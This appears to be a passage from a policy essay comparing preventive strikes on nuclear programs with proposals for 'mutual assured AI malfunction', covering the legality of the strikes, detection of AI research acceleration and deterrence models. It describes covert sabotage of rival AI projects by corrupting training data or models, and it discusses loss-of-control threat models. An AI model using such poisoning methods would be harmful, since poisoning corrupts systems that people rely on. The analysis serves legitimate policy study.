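Some lawyers therefore want a looser test of imminence. Nicholas Tsagourias argues in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) that imminence should also depend on how catastrophic the attack would be, the enemy's capabilities and record, and whether this is the defender's last chance to act. Britain, Australia and the United States have accepted versions of this. Terry Gill replies in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025) that if an attack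 can lie at some indefinite point in the future, self-defense becomes almost the same as preventive war. Even on a generous reading, Gill would require persuasive evidence that the enemy could soon launch a serious attack, had taken concrete steps toward one, and could not be stopped any other way.

The attacker is the first to judge whether force is necessary, usually relying on secret intelligence. But Article 51, like the treaty in the Nicaragua case, lacks the words "it considers", so a court with jurisdiction can decide that for itself.

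### Four cases compared

The table treats the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 as one case because the second continued the dispute over the first.

| | Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Iraq would use a reactor to make bombs | Syria was secretly building a reactor for a weapons program | Iran's enrichment could lead to a bomb | Iran was close to a bomb; in 2026, it remained a threat and diplomacy had failed |
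| Evidence | The reactor's design and Iraq's related purchases | Photographs from inside and satellite images | Centrifuges that Iran had declared to inspectors | Highly enriched uranium and secret intelligence; in 2026, also missiles and past attacks |
| Act | Israeli air raid | Israeli air raid | Computer sabotage, widely attributed to the United States and Israel | Israeli and American bombing |
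| Damage | Loss of the reactor before it started operating | Loss of the reactor before it started operating | About 1,000 broken centrifuges | Destruction of or severe damage to three enrichment plants |
| Target's response | A secret enrichment program | Denial and demolition of the ruins | Replacement of the machines | Missile attacks and an end to most inspections |
| Legal reaction | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council | Very little | No ruling by a court or the Council | A divided Council and strong criticism from lawyers |

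### Did the Osirak raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's government expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and wanted to act before it was fueled because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted inspections, whereas Israel had not joined the treaty.

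Twelve days later the UN Security Council condemned the raid by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favor. *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* called the attack a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, recognized Iraq's right to redress and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection, but imposed no sanctions. The American position, quoted in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, was that there was no evidence of an Iraqi plan to attack Israel, and that a state's ability to injure or even destroy another was not enough to justify force.

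Defenders of the raid argue that without it Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) tested that claim against newly available Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found mixed effects. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. A decade later, that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb.

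The raid may therefore have delayed the earliest possible bomb while making an eventual one more likely. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of building a bomb within five years if nobody attacks, and would otherwise give up. An attack that makes a bomb impossible for five years but raises the chance of one within ten years to 60% reduces the risk over five years and increases it over ten. Nobody knows the real figures for Iraq, because nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor. It was the Gulf War and the inspections after it that stopped the program that followed the raid.

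Secrecy also made Iraq's nuclear program harder to judge. Inspectors could visit Osirak, but they did not know about much of the program that replaced it. American agencies underestimated that program in 1990, and their surprise when they later found it contributed to their overestimating Iraq's program before the 2003 invasion.

### Why did Israel bomb Syria's reactor when the United States would not?

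In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria and shared them with the United States. American agencies were highly confident that the building was a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped build it. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush was unwilling to bomb it on that basis and preferred diplomacy, but Israel destroyed it on 6 September.

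The two allies had much the same evidence but different thresholds for acting on it. Israel, which would have been within reach of a Syrian bomb, was more worried about missing a breach. The United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier on mistaken intelligence, so it had special reason to fear a false alarm.

Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, demolished the ruins and built over them. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been one, so Israel was probably right about what it had bombed. Syria didn't retaliate and is not known to have built another reactor. The raid may not be the only reason, because Syria had depended on foreign help and a single main site, and a civil war began there in 2011.

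Israel did not officially acknowledge its raid on Syria until 2018. Gill attributes the muted public reaction to both governments' secrecy, and warns that silence doesn't amount to legal acceptance. But Gill thinks other states may excuse some unlawful force if a negotiated settlement is virtually impossible and the attacker does no more than the emergency requires. The Syrian raid is a possible example.

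### Sabotage without bombs

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and no government has officially admitted making it. The worm probably broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the site, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet seems to have caused only a limited delay, though it killed nobody and did not start a war. Its discovery let Iran study the code and fix the weaknesses the worm had exploited.

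### How close was Iran to a bomb in 2025?

By June 2025 Iran had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, meaning that 60% of it was uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only NPT party without nuclear weapons to have made uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon, so the stock was enough for ten if Iran enriched it further.

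On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that American agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June President Trump told reporters that he didn't care what Gabbard had said and that Iran was very close to having a bomb.

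Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could make a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months. The Israeli military cited intelligence that senior scientists had secretly carried out experiments needed to make one. In a letter to the Security Council, quoted by Just Security, Israel described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs.

These judgments were partly about different questions. Tsagourias quotes an April interview in which Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran did not have a weapon but had the material for several and was months rather than years from having one. Iran could have been that close without having decided to build one, and legally, possessing the material does not by itself make an attack imminent. Tsagourias nevertheless considers Israel's attack lawful, given Iran's threats, its support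 for armed groups that had attacked Israel and the scale of a nuclear strike. This argument relies heavily on Israeli intelligence that outsiders could not check.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations, which amounted to non-compliance with its inspection agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The board called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance urgently, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb or authorize force.

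Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked on the day of the visit, so the inspectors had to cancel. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

Israel bombed nuclear and missile sites and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June by attacking nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting on 24 June. Several Western governments, including France and Germany, reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, as Just Security notes. Milanovic thought the attack almost certainly illegal. Gill agreed that it was unlawful and also thought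 it inexcusable, because negotiations were continuing and the force went well beyond what was needed to bring Iran to an agreement.

### What did the 2025 strikes destroy?

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Estimates of the resulting delay ranged from months to years:

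- Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the main sites.
- A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months.
- The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- The Pentagon's spokesman later gave a figure of one to two years.
- Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

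Some of these estimates are compatible. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges could take years, while a small hidden plant might enrich enough of the surviving uranium for a bomb much sooner. The most useful estimate would be the time to a first weapon, but it depends on how much uranium survived and whether Iran has hidden centrifuges, neither of which the IAEA can determine.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium before the war. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact. Diplomats think Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to those tunnels. It asked to inspect the site, and Iran refused. The traffic could have come from repairs,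 guards or the removal of uranium, and satellite images could not show which.

Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions by the time Iran ended that agreement on 20 November. That same day, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution requesting more information about the stockpile. The agency would normally check such highly enriched material every month.

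Before June 2025 inspectors could measure most of the dangerous material, but after the strikes governments had to guess. If the strikes did delay an Iranian bomb, they also made it harder to know how long the delay would last or to notice when it ended.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed Khamenei, whose decision not to authorize a weapon had been central to the American assessment a year earlier. Grossi had attended American-Iranian negotiations in Geneva two days before the attack, and the Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

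The United States gave its explanation ten days after the first strikes, in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It claimed self-defense and the defense of Israel, and accused Iran of expanding missile production to shield a renewed nuclear effort. It cited Iranian conduct going back to the 1979 hostage crisis to show that the threat was imminent, and said that peaceful measures had been "attempted and exhausted".

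Statements by American officials undercut this. Shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was "not enriching right now", though it was trying to gain the ability to do so. In March the head of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. One Just Security article objects that past wrongs, however serious, don't create a permanent right to attack. Another calls the war a "textbook example" of a violation of Article 2(4). According to Al-Monitor (2026), Russia and China condemned only the American and Israeli strikes at the Security Council, while other members mainly criticized Iran.

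The new attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. The attacks did not help anyone find the uranium. In June, The Korea Times (2026) described the IAEA's latest reports as showing very little change from those issued just before the war.

The United States then tried to negotiate with Iran for what bombing had not achieved. A memorandum the two governments signed in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials who read the draft to reporters (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). It began a 60-day period to settle the nuclear program and other issues. But within days Iran ruled out inspections of the sites bombed in 2025 (Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). The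 same month, the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance.

In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief also ruled out inspections as long as the agency refused to condemn the attacks (Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026)). Iran has good reason to fear that information about its sites could help an attacker, but it would have the same reason to keep inspectors away if it were hiding a weapons program.

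By early December the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports. Iran's security chief insisted that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, and its parliament was considering leaving the NPT. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to attack again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. There was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb, which is consistent both with the strikes having delayed a bomb and with the American assessment that Iran had not been building one.

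### What happens across more cases?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear program of a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states had sharply different foreign policy interests.

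All three conditions concern how threatening the target seems, not how close it is to a bomb. This is understandable, since few governments would worry about a friendly democracy's reactor, but it means that the states most likely to attack are also the most inclined to believe the worst about the target. If state A and state B are rivals in AI, each will tend to assume the worst about the other's ambiguous activity. Governments keep many plans to attack secret, so the study's data probably omit some occasions when leaders considered an attack and decided against it.

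*Attacking the Atom* (2011) examines past attacks on nuclear facilities, including wartime raids and the strikes on Osirak and Syria. For each one, Kreps and Fuhrmann asked how the program would probably have developed without the attack. Some attacks delayed a program and others made little difference. These comparisons depend on judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Wartime cases are especially hard to interpret, since Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991 also lost a war. The study predates the bombing of Iran, the largest test so far of whether force can stop an advanced enrichment program.

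### Would a strike on an AI project work better?

A large data center is at least as easy a target as an enrichment plant. It stands above ground and contains chips that B may struggle to replace. The delay a strike causes depends on the size of the training run. Suppose B has 100,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier and A destroys three quarters of them. The time B needs to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP rises only from 7 hours to 28. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, it rises from about 290 days to more than three years.

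Better methods would shorten that delay. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, B could wait a year, run the smaller job on its remaining chips and finish about two years after the strike. Without the strike, it would have finished in about ten months. The strike would delay B by a little over a year, provided B bought no new chips and had no hidden ones.

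If B has already trained the model, bombing the data center may achieve almost nothing. Iran's uranium survived the loss of its enrichment plants because Iran could store it elsewhere, and a trained model is even easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could one day weigh Iran's enriched uranium to account for it, since the quantity is fixed, but A could never be sure it had destroyed every copy of the model.

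A would also have trouble choosing when to strike. Israel could watch Osirak being built and strike before the reactor held fuel. A could watch B build a data center, but the building would look the same when B switched it from permitted work to a forbidden run. If A struck during construction, it would be acting on B's capability alone, which the United States called insufficient in 1981. If A waited for proof of a forbidden run, it might be too late. B's researchers could also find a more efficient method, which satellites would not detect and bombing would not destroy.

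The risk of retaliation is the greatest difference between these strikes and a strike on data centers. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, yet Iran still fired missiles at Israel and an American base and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, when it had only a small arsenal, but neither went ahead. If A and B are the United States and China, each now has a far larger arsenal than China had in 1969. A would have to be very sure of its judgment, and very afraid of missing a breach, to bomb data centers on B's territory.

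A strike could also destroy the means of checking the halt. B would probably expel A's inspectors, as Iran shut out the IAEA's. It would probably also spread its remaining chips among smaller sites. B would then have more reason to build the forbidden model, and A would know less about whether it was doing so.

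## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and could rivals judge when to act?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project of its own that could make it dominant. A state could see the large data centers that a rival needs for such a project. It would have much more trouble judging whether the rival had crossed the line that justifies sabotage, because even people with access to an AI company's private data disagree about whether such lines have been crossed.

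Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that A has a reason to stop B from building superintelligence whether it expects B to keep control of the AI or lose it. If B keeps control, it might use the AI to find A's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down any missiles A fired in retaliation. If B loses control, the AI threatens A as well as B.

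They consider the second fear at least as serious as the first. They think loss of control is highly likely if people let AIs improve AIs at full speed. They also think a government afraid of losing the race might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

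### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, which A would climb only as far as it had to:

1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages and hacking their phones.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or on the power plant that supplies it.
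4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary to stop a rival's AI project. Training runs often disappoint even when nobody interferes, so a state could degrade a rival's run without leaving obvious signs. The same uncertainty could mislead the rival, which might mistake an ordinary software bug for sabotage and retaliate.

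The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks first because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, however, A would sabotage B's project before B had attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It is prevention in the sense used earlier, so A has to act on a forecast.

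The supporting measures also borrow from the Cold War. The ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in the same spirit not to fortify their data centers. They also want governments to:

- tell each other in advance what they would do at each step of the ladder
- build data centers far from cities
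- keep AI chips away from smugglers and reckless regimes
- develop better cyberweapons, so that they need not use missiles
- let rivals inspect their sites, and set up off-switches that several states control together.

### Is MAIM a description or a policy?

MAIM is both a description and a recommendation, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not always separate the two. They write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since each can spy on and sabotage the other and has reason to. In this account, states only need to recognize their situation. But the paper also recommends the measures listed above.

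Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they can't tell which claim the paper is making. A commenter defending the paper under their essay concedes the point and separates the fact that AI projects depend on huge, vulnerable data centers from the recommendation that states should preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes.

The factual claim is stronger about vulnerability than about deterrence. A's readiness to attack can't restrain B if B doesn't know about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why, apart from export controls, nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Sabotage might be happening in secret, but then it wouldn't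 deter rivals who were unaware of it.

MAIM is also an alternative to the conditional halt. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium that starts when a test reveals a dangerous capability, because armed forces want those capabilities and nobody can verify that a rival has stopped. They expect states to break such a treaty unless it is backed by the threat of force. MAIM would replace the promise to stop with a threat, but it would still need a trigger and someone to judge whether it has been met.

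### Who judges, and what do they judge?

Each rival judges for itself whether a project poses an unacceptable risk, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes it does. That gives A more freedom than any of the security clauses discussed earlier, because there is no text to interpret, no duty to give reasons and no court to review whether A's belief is honest. Since one rival's belief is enough, the most fearful or worst-informed rival in effect sets the standard for all of them.

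A must judge how capable B's AI is, whether B can keep control of it, and whether B is seeking dominance. Until B admits inspectors, A's evidence would come mostly from spying.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defense, that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and can count as an act of war, and that norms will adapt as governments understand the danger. Their reply is more a prediction about the law than a description of it. A training run is not an armed attack, and even hacking that fell short of force would count as a countermeasure only if B had already breached a legal obligation.

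### The red line

Hendrycks and colleagues most clearly propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They exclude research in which AI only assists people, so their line is almost the same as the trigger A and B chose for their halt.

They chose it because a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Even if it made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that speed, the seven-month lead that Finke estimates the United States has would be worth almost six years of progress at the old rate. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate, since China has stayed only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could break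 that pattern.

MIRI notes that the paper's appendix also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities. Virology could hardly serve as a future threshold, since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves report that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests.

### Could a rival see B cross it?

Companies automate research a little at a time, so rivals would have no signal as unmistakable as an incoming missile. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, calls this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step looks big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power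 grid. Courts also enforce vague words such as "reasonable". States could clarify a vague line through regular talks and, if those failed, through mild sabotage as a warning.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a government knows when it is attacking a grid, but a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know that it has passed a rival's limit. "Reasonable" works in law because a judge eventually decides what it means, and MAIM has no one in that role.

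Speed is another difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough before its rivals clearly understood it. If each side fears this, each may attack early because it expects the other to. MIRI adds that a line at the start of a recursion is about as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If those projections are wrong, they say, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line.

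Their reply concerns how long a recursion lasts, but A has to act in the time left after it notices. If a recursion takes six months and A needs five to detect and confirm it, A has one month to work through the ladder.

A might also watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centers are visible, but Arnold points out that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less than comparable American ones, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Analysts could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, American analysts might think it was racing to build superintelligence.

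Finally, B will hide what it can. It may release false information to seem further behind than it is, and it may treat A's spying as an attempt to steal its research. Even an open society is hard to monitor. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that a frightened state might attack with or without a doctrine, and that intelligence agencies will spy on rival laboratories anyway, helped by what they describe as remarkably lax security at most of them. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But it doesn't show that A's judgments would be accurate, and a policy of sabotage makes each mistaken judgment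 more dangerous.

### What people inside the companies can see

A foreign government would have to judge from outside how much AI is speeding up a laboratory's research, which even people inside the laboratories find hard to judge. In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

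Both statements can be true, because AI may make each new model better without making the whole research process much faster. The interview also came some weeks after the report, and Google released four models in between. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. The laboratory's figures can support either impression, since AI writes over 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

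Suppose A's analysts are watching Google. "Recursive self-improvement" is the older term that Hendrycks and colleagues refined into "intelligence recursion", so the head of the laboratory has publicly come close to naming the red line. One analyst could quote the interview accurately and report that Google was crossing the line, while another could quote the October report just as accurately and say that Google was nowhere near it.

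Anthropic gave outsiders a much closer look when a small team from METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

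METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. The public can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, even differed over Anthropic's own wording and limits. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

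METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic had written these thresholds itself and had given METR access to much of its private data, and A would have neither advantage in judging B.

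Outsiders can underestimate or overestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looks only at released models could miss an acceleration that is clear when unreleased models are included. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, warns that extrapolating from benchmarks can overstate the length of tasks AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data support, and 41 times longer than Google's do. Better tests may not arrive in time, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

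### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose 5% of the rival projects that A watches have crossed the line. A has one warning sign, such as a laboratory suddenly moving most of its chips to internal research, which appears at 80% of the projects that have crossed the line and 10% of those that haven't. These numbers are invented, but a sign this accurate would be fairly good.

Out of 1,000 projects, 50 have crossed the line and 40 of those show the sign. Of the other 950, 95 show it too. The chance that a project with the sign has really crossed the line is therefore

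$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%.$$

About seven in ten warnings are false. The sign rarely flags an innocent project, but innocent projects outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so most of the projects it flags are innocent.

A second sign of the same quality would change this a great deal if it were independent of the first. Both signs would appear at 32 of the 50 projects that have crossed the line, but at only 9 or 10 of the 950 that haven't.

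| What A observes | Chance that the project has crossed the line |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One sign | 30% |
| One sign, while the second is absent | 9% |
| Both signs, fully independent | 77% |
| Both signs, when half of the false first signs also produce a false second one | 40% |
| Both signs, when the second always accompanies the first | 30% |

A government with the 10% threshold from the earlier example would act on one sign alone, even though most of its targets would be innocent. If it first looked for the second sign and didn't find it, it would not act. A government that weighed the two errors equally would wait for both signs, and would miss 18 of the 50 dangerous projects, compared with 10 if it acted on the first sign alone.

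The last two rows of the table matter most in practice, because signs often share a cause. A new cloud service would raise both B's chip purchases and its electricity use. Two agencies may rely on one informant, as several agencies did before the invasion of Iraq. A should therefore ask what innocent event could produce both signs, and look for evidence that this event would not produce. B can also hide signs. If concealment cuts the share of dangerous projects that show the first sign from 80% to 40%, the chance that a project without the sign is dangerous roughly triples, from about 1% to 3%.

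The starting figure of 5% is also a guess. After seeing one sign, a government that started at 1% would put the chance at only 7%, while one that started at 20% would put it at 67%. The two could share all their intelligence and still honestly disagree, and under MAIM the more suspicious one can act alone. False warnings also become more likely as more states watch. If five states watched an innocent project, each relying on an independent sign with a 10% false alarm rate, there would be a 41% chance that at least one received a false warning.

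### Clearer lines and shared monitoring

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A could monitor both from outside far more confidently than it could monitor B's research. MIRI accepts that this line would stop a great deal of harmless and useful AI. Such a line would also turn MAIM into something close to a general halt enforced by threats.

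Arnold would instead track more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. Given the arithmetic above, more indicators help only to the extent that they don't all rise and fall together.

States could also set a numerical limit on autonomy. If 88% of Google's code changes need repeated human guidance, about 12% do not, and a treaty might cap that share at 50%. But a developer could stay under the limit by having an employee comment on every change, and A could check the figure only with access to B's internal records.

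Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to provide that access. They model them on the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Inspections would help A avoid sabotaging a data center that only runs chatbots. MIRI finds the reasoning circular, because A is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet it needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on their own spies at first and move to inspections as they see the danger of guessing. That would resolve the circularity, but A's judgments would be least reliable in the early years, when spying was its only source of evidence.

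B might refuse inspectors who could learn its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect the facility instead, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complies. They call this speculative, and Arnold objects that a deterrent shouldn't depend on tools that don't exist yet. B would also need proof that the AI inspector was not working for A.

A deeper problem is that nobody has a test that would reveal a dangerous AI and convince experts on both sides. Inspectors under the INF Treaty did have such a test for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that they could tell two outwardly identical Russian missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, in which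 states share information about their military AI without accepting limits on it. Such exchanges could at least give A a better starting estimate than 5%.

The signs A relies on will also become less useful over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a dangerous project needs. A project that fits in a smaller building is harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades either, and they hope states will use the time to build verification.

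## Would the threat of sabotage stop an AI project?

The threat of sabotage could slow an AI project, but on its own it probably would not stop a determined rival. It would work better as a backup to an agreement that set limits in advance and let each side check that the other was complying.

Deterrence means making an action so unattractive that a rival decides against it. A's threat to sabotage B's project can stop it only if A is able to carry out the threat, and if an attack would either defeat the project or harm B more than the project is worth. B must also believe that A will attack if the project continues and will leave B alone if it stops. MIRI uses a longer checklist, which includes a red line that A can monitor but omits B's expectation of being left alone.

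A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Let $c$ be the chance that A attacks if B continues, and $u$ the chance that A attacks even though B has stopped. Let $e$ be the chance that an attack defeats the project. Let $G$ be what B gains by finishing the project, and $L$ what an attack costs B beyond the project itself, such as other damage or a wider conflict. B expects $(1-ce)G - cL$ if it continues and $-uL$ if it stops, so it should stop if

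$$(c-u)L > (1-ce)G.$$

If an attack is nearly certain to happen and succeed, the right side is close to zero and even a small extra loss deters B. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. If sabotage is unreliable, A has to raise $L$ by threatening things B values more than the project, which is deterrence by punishment.

### Can A do enough damage?

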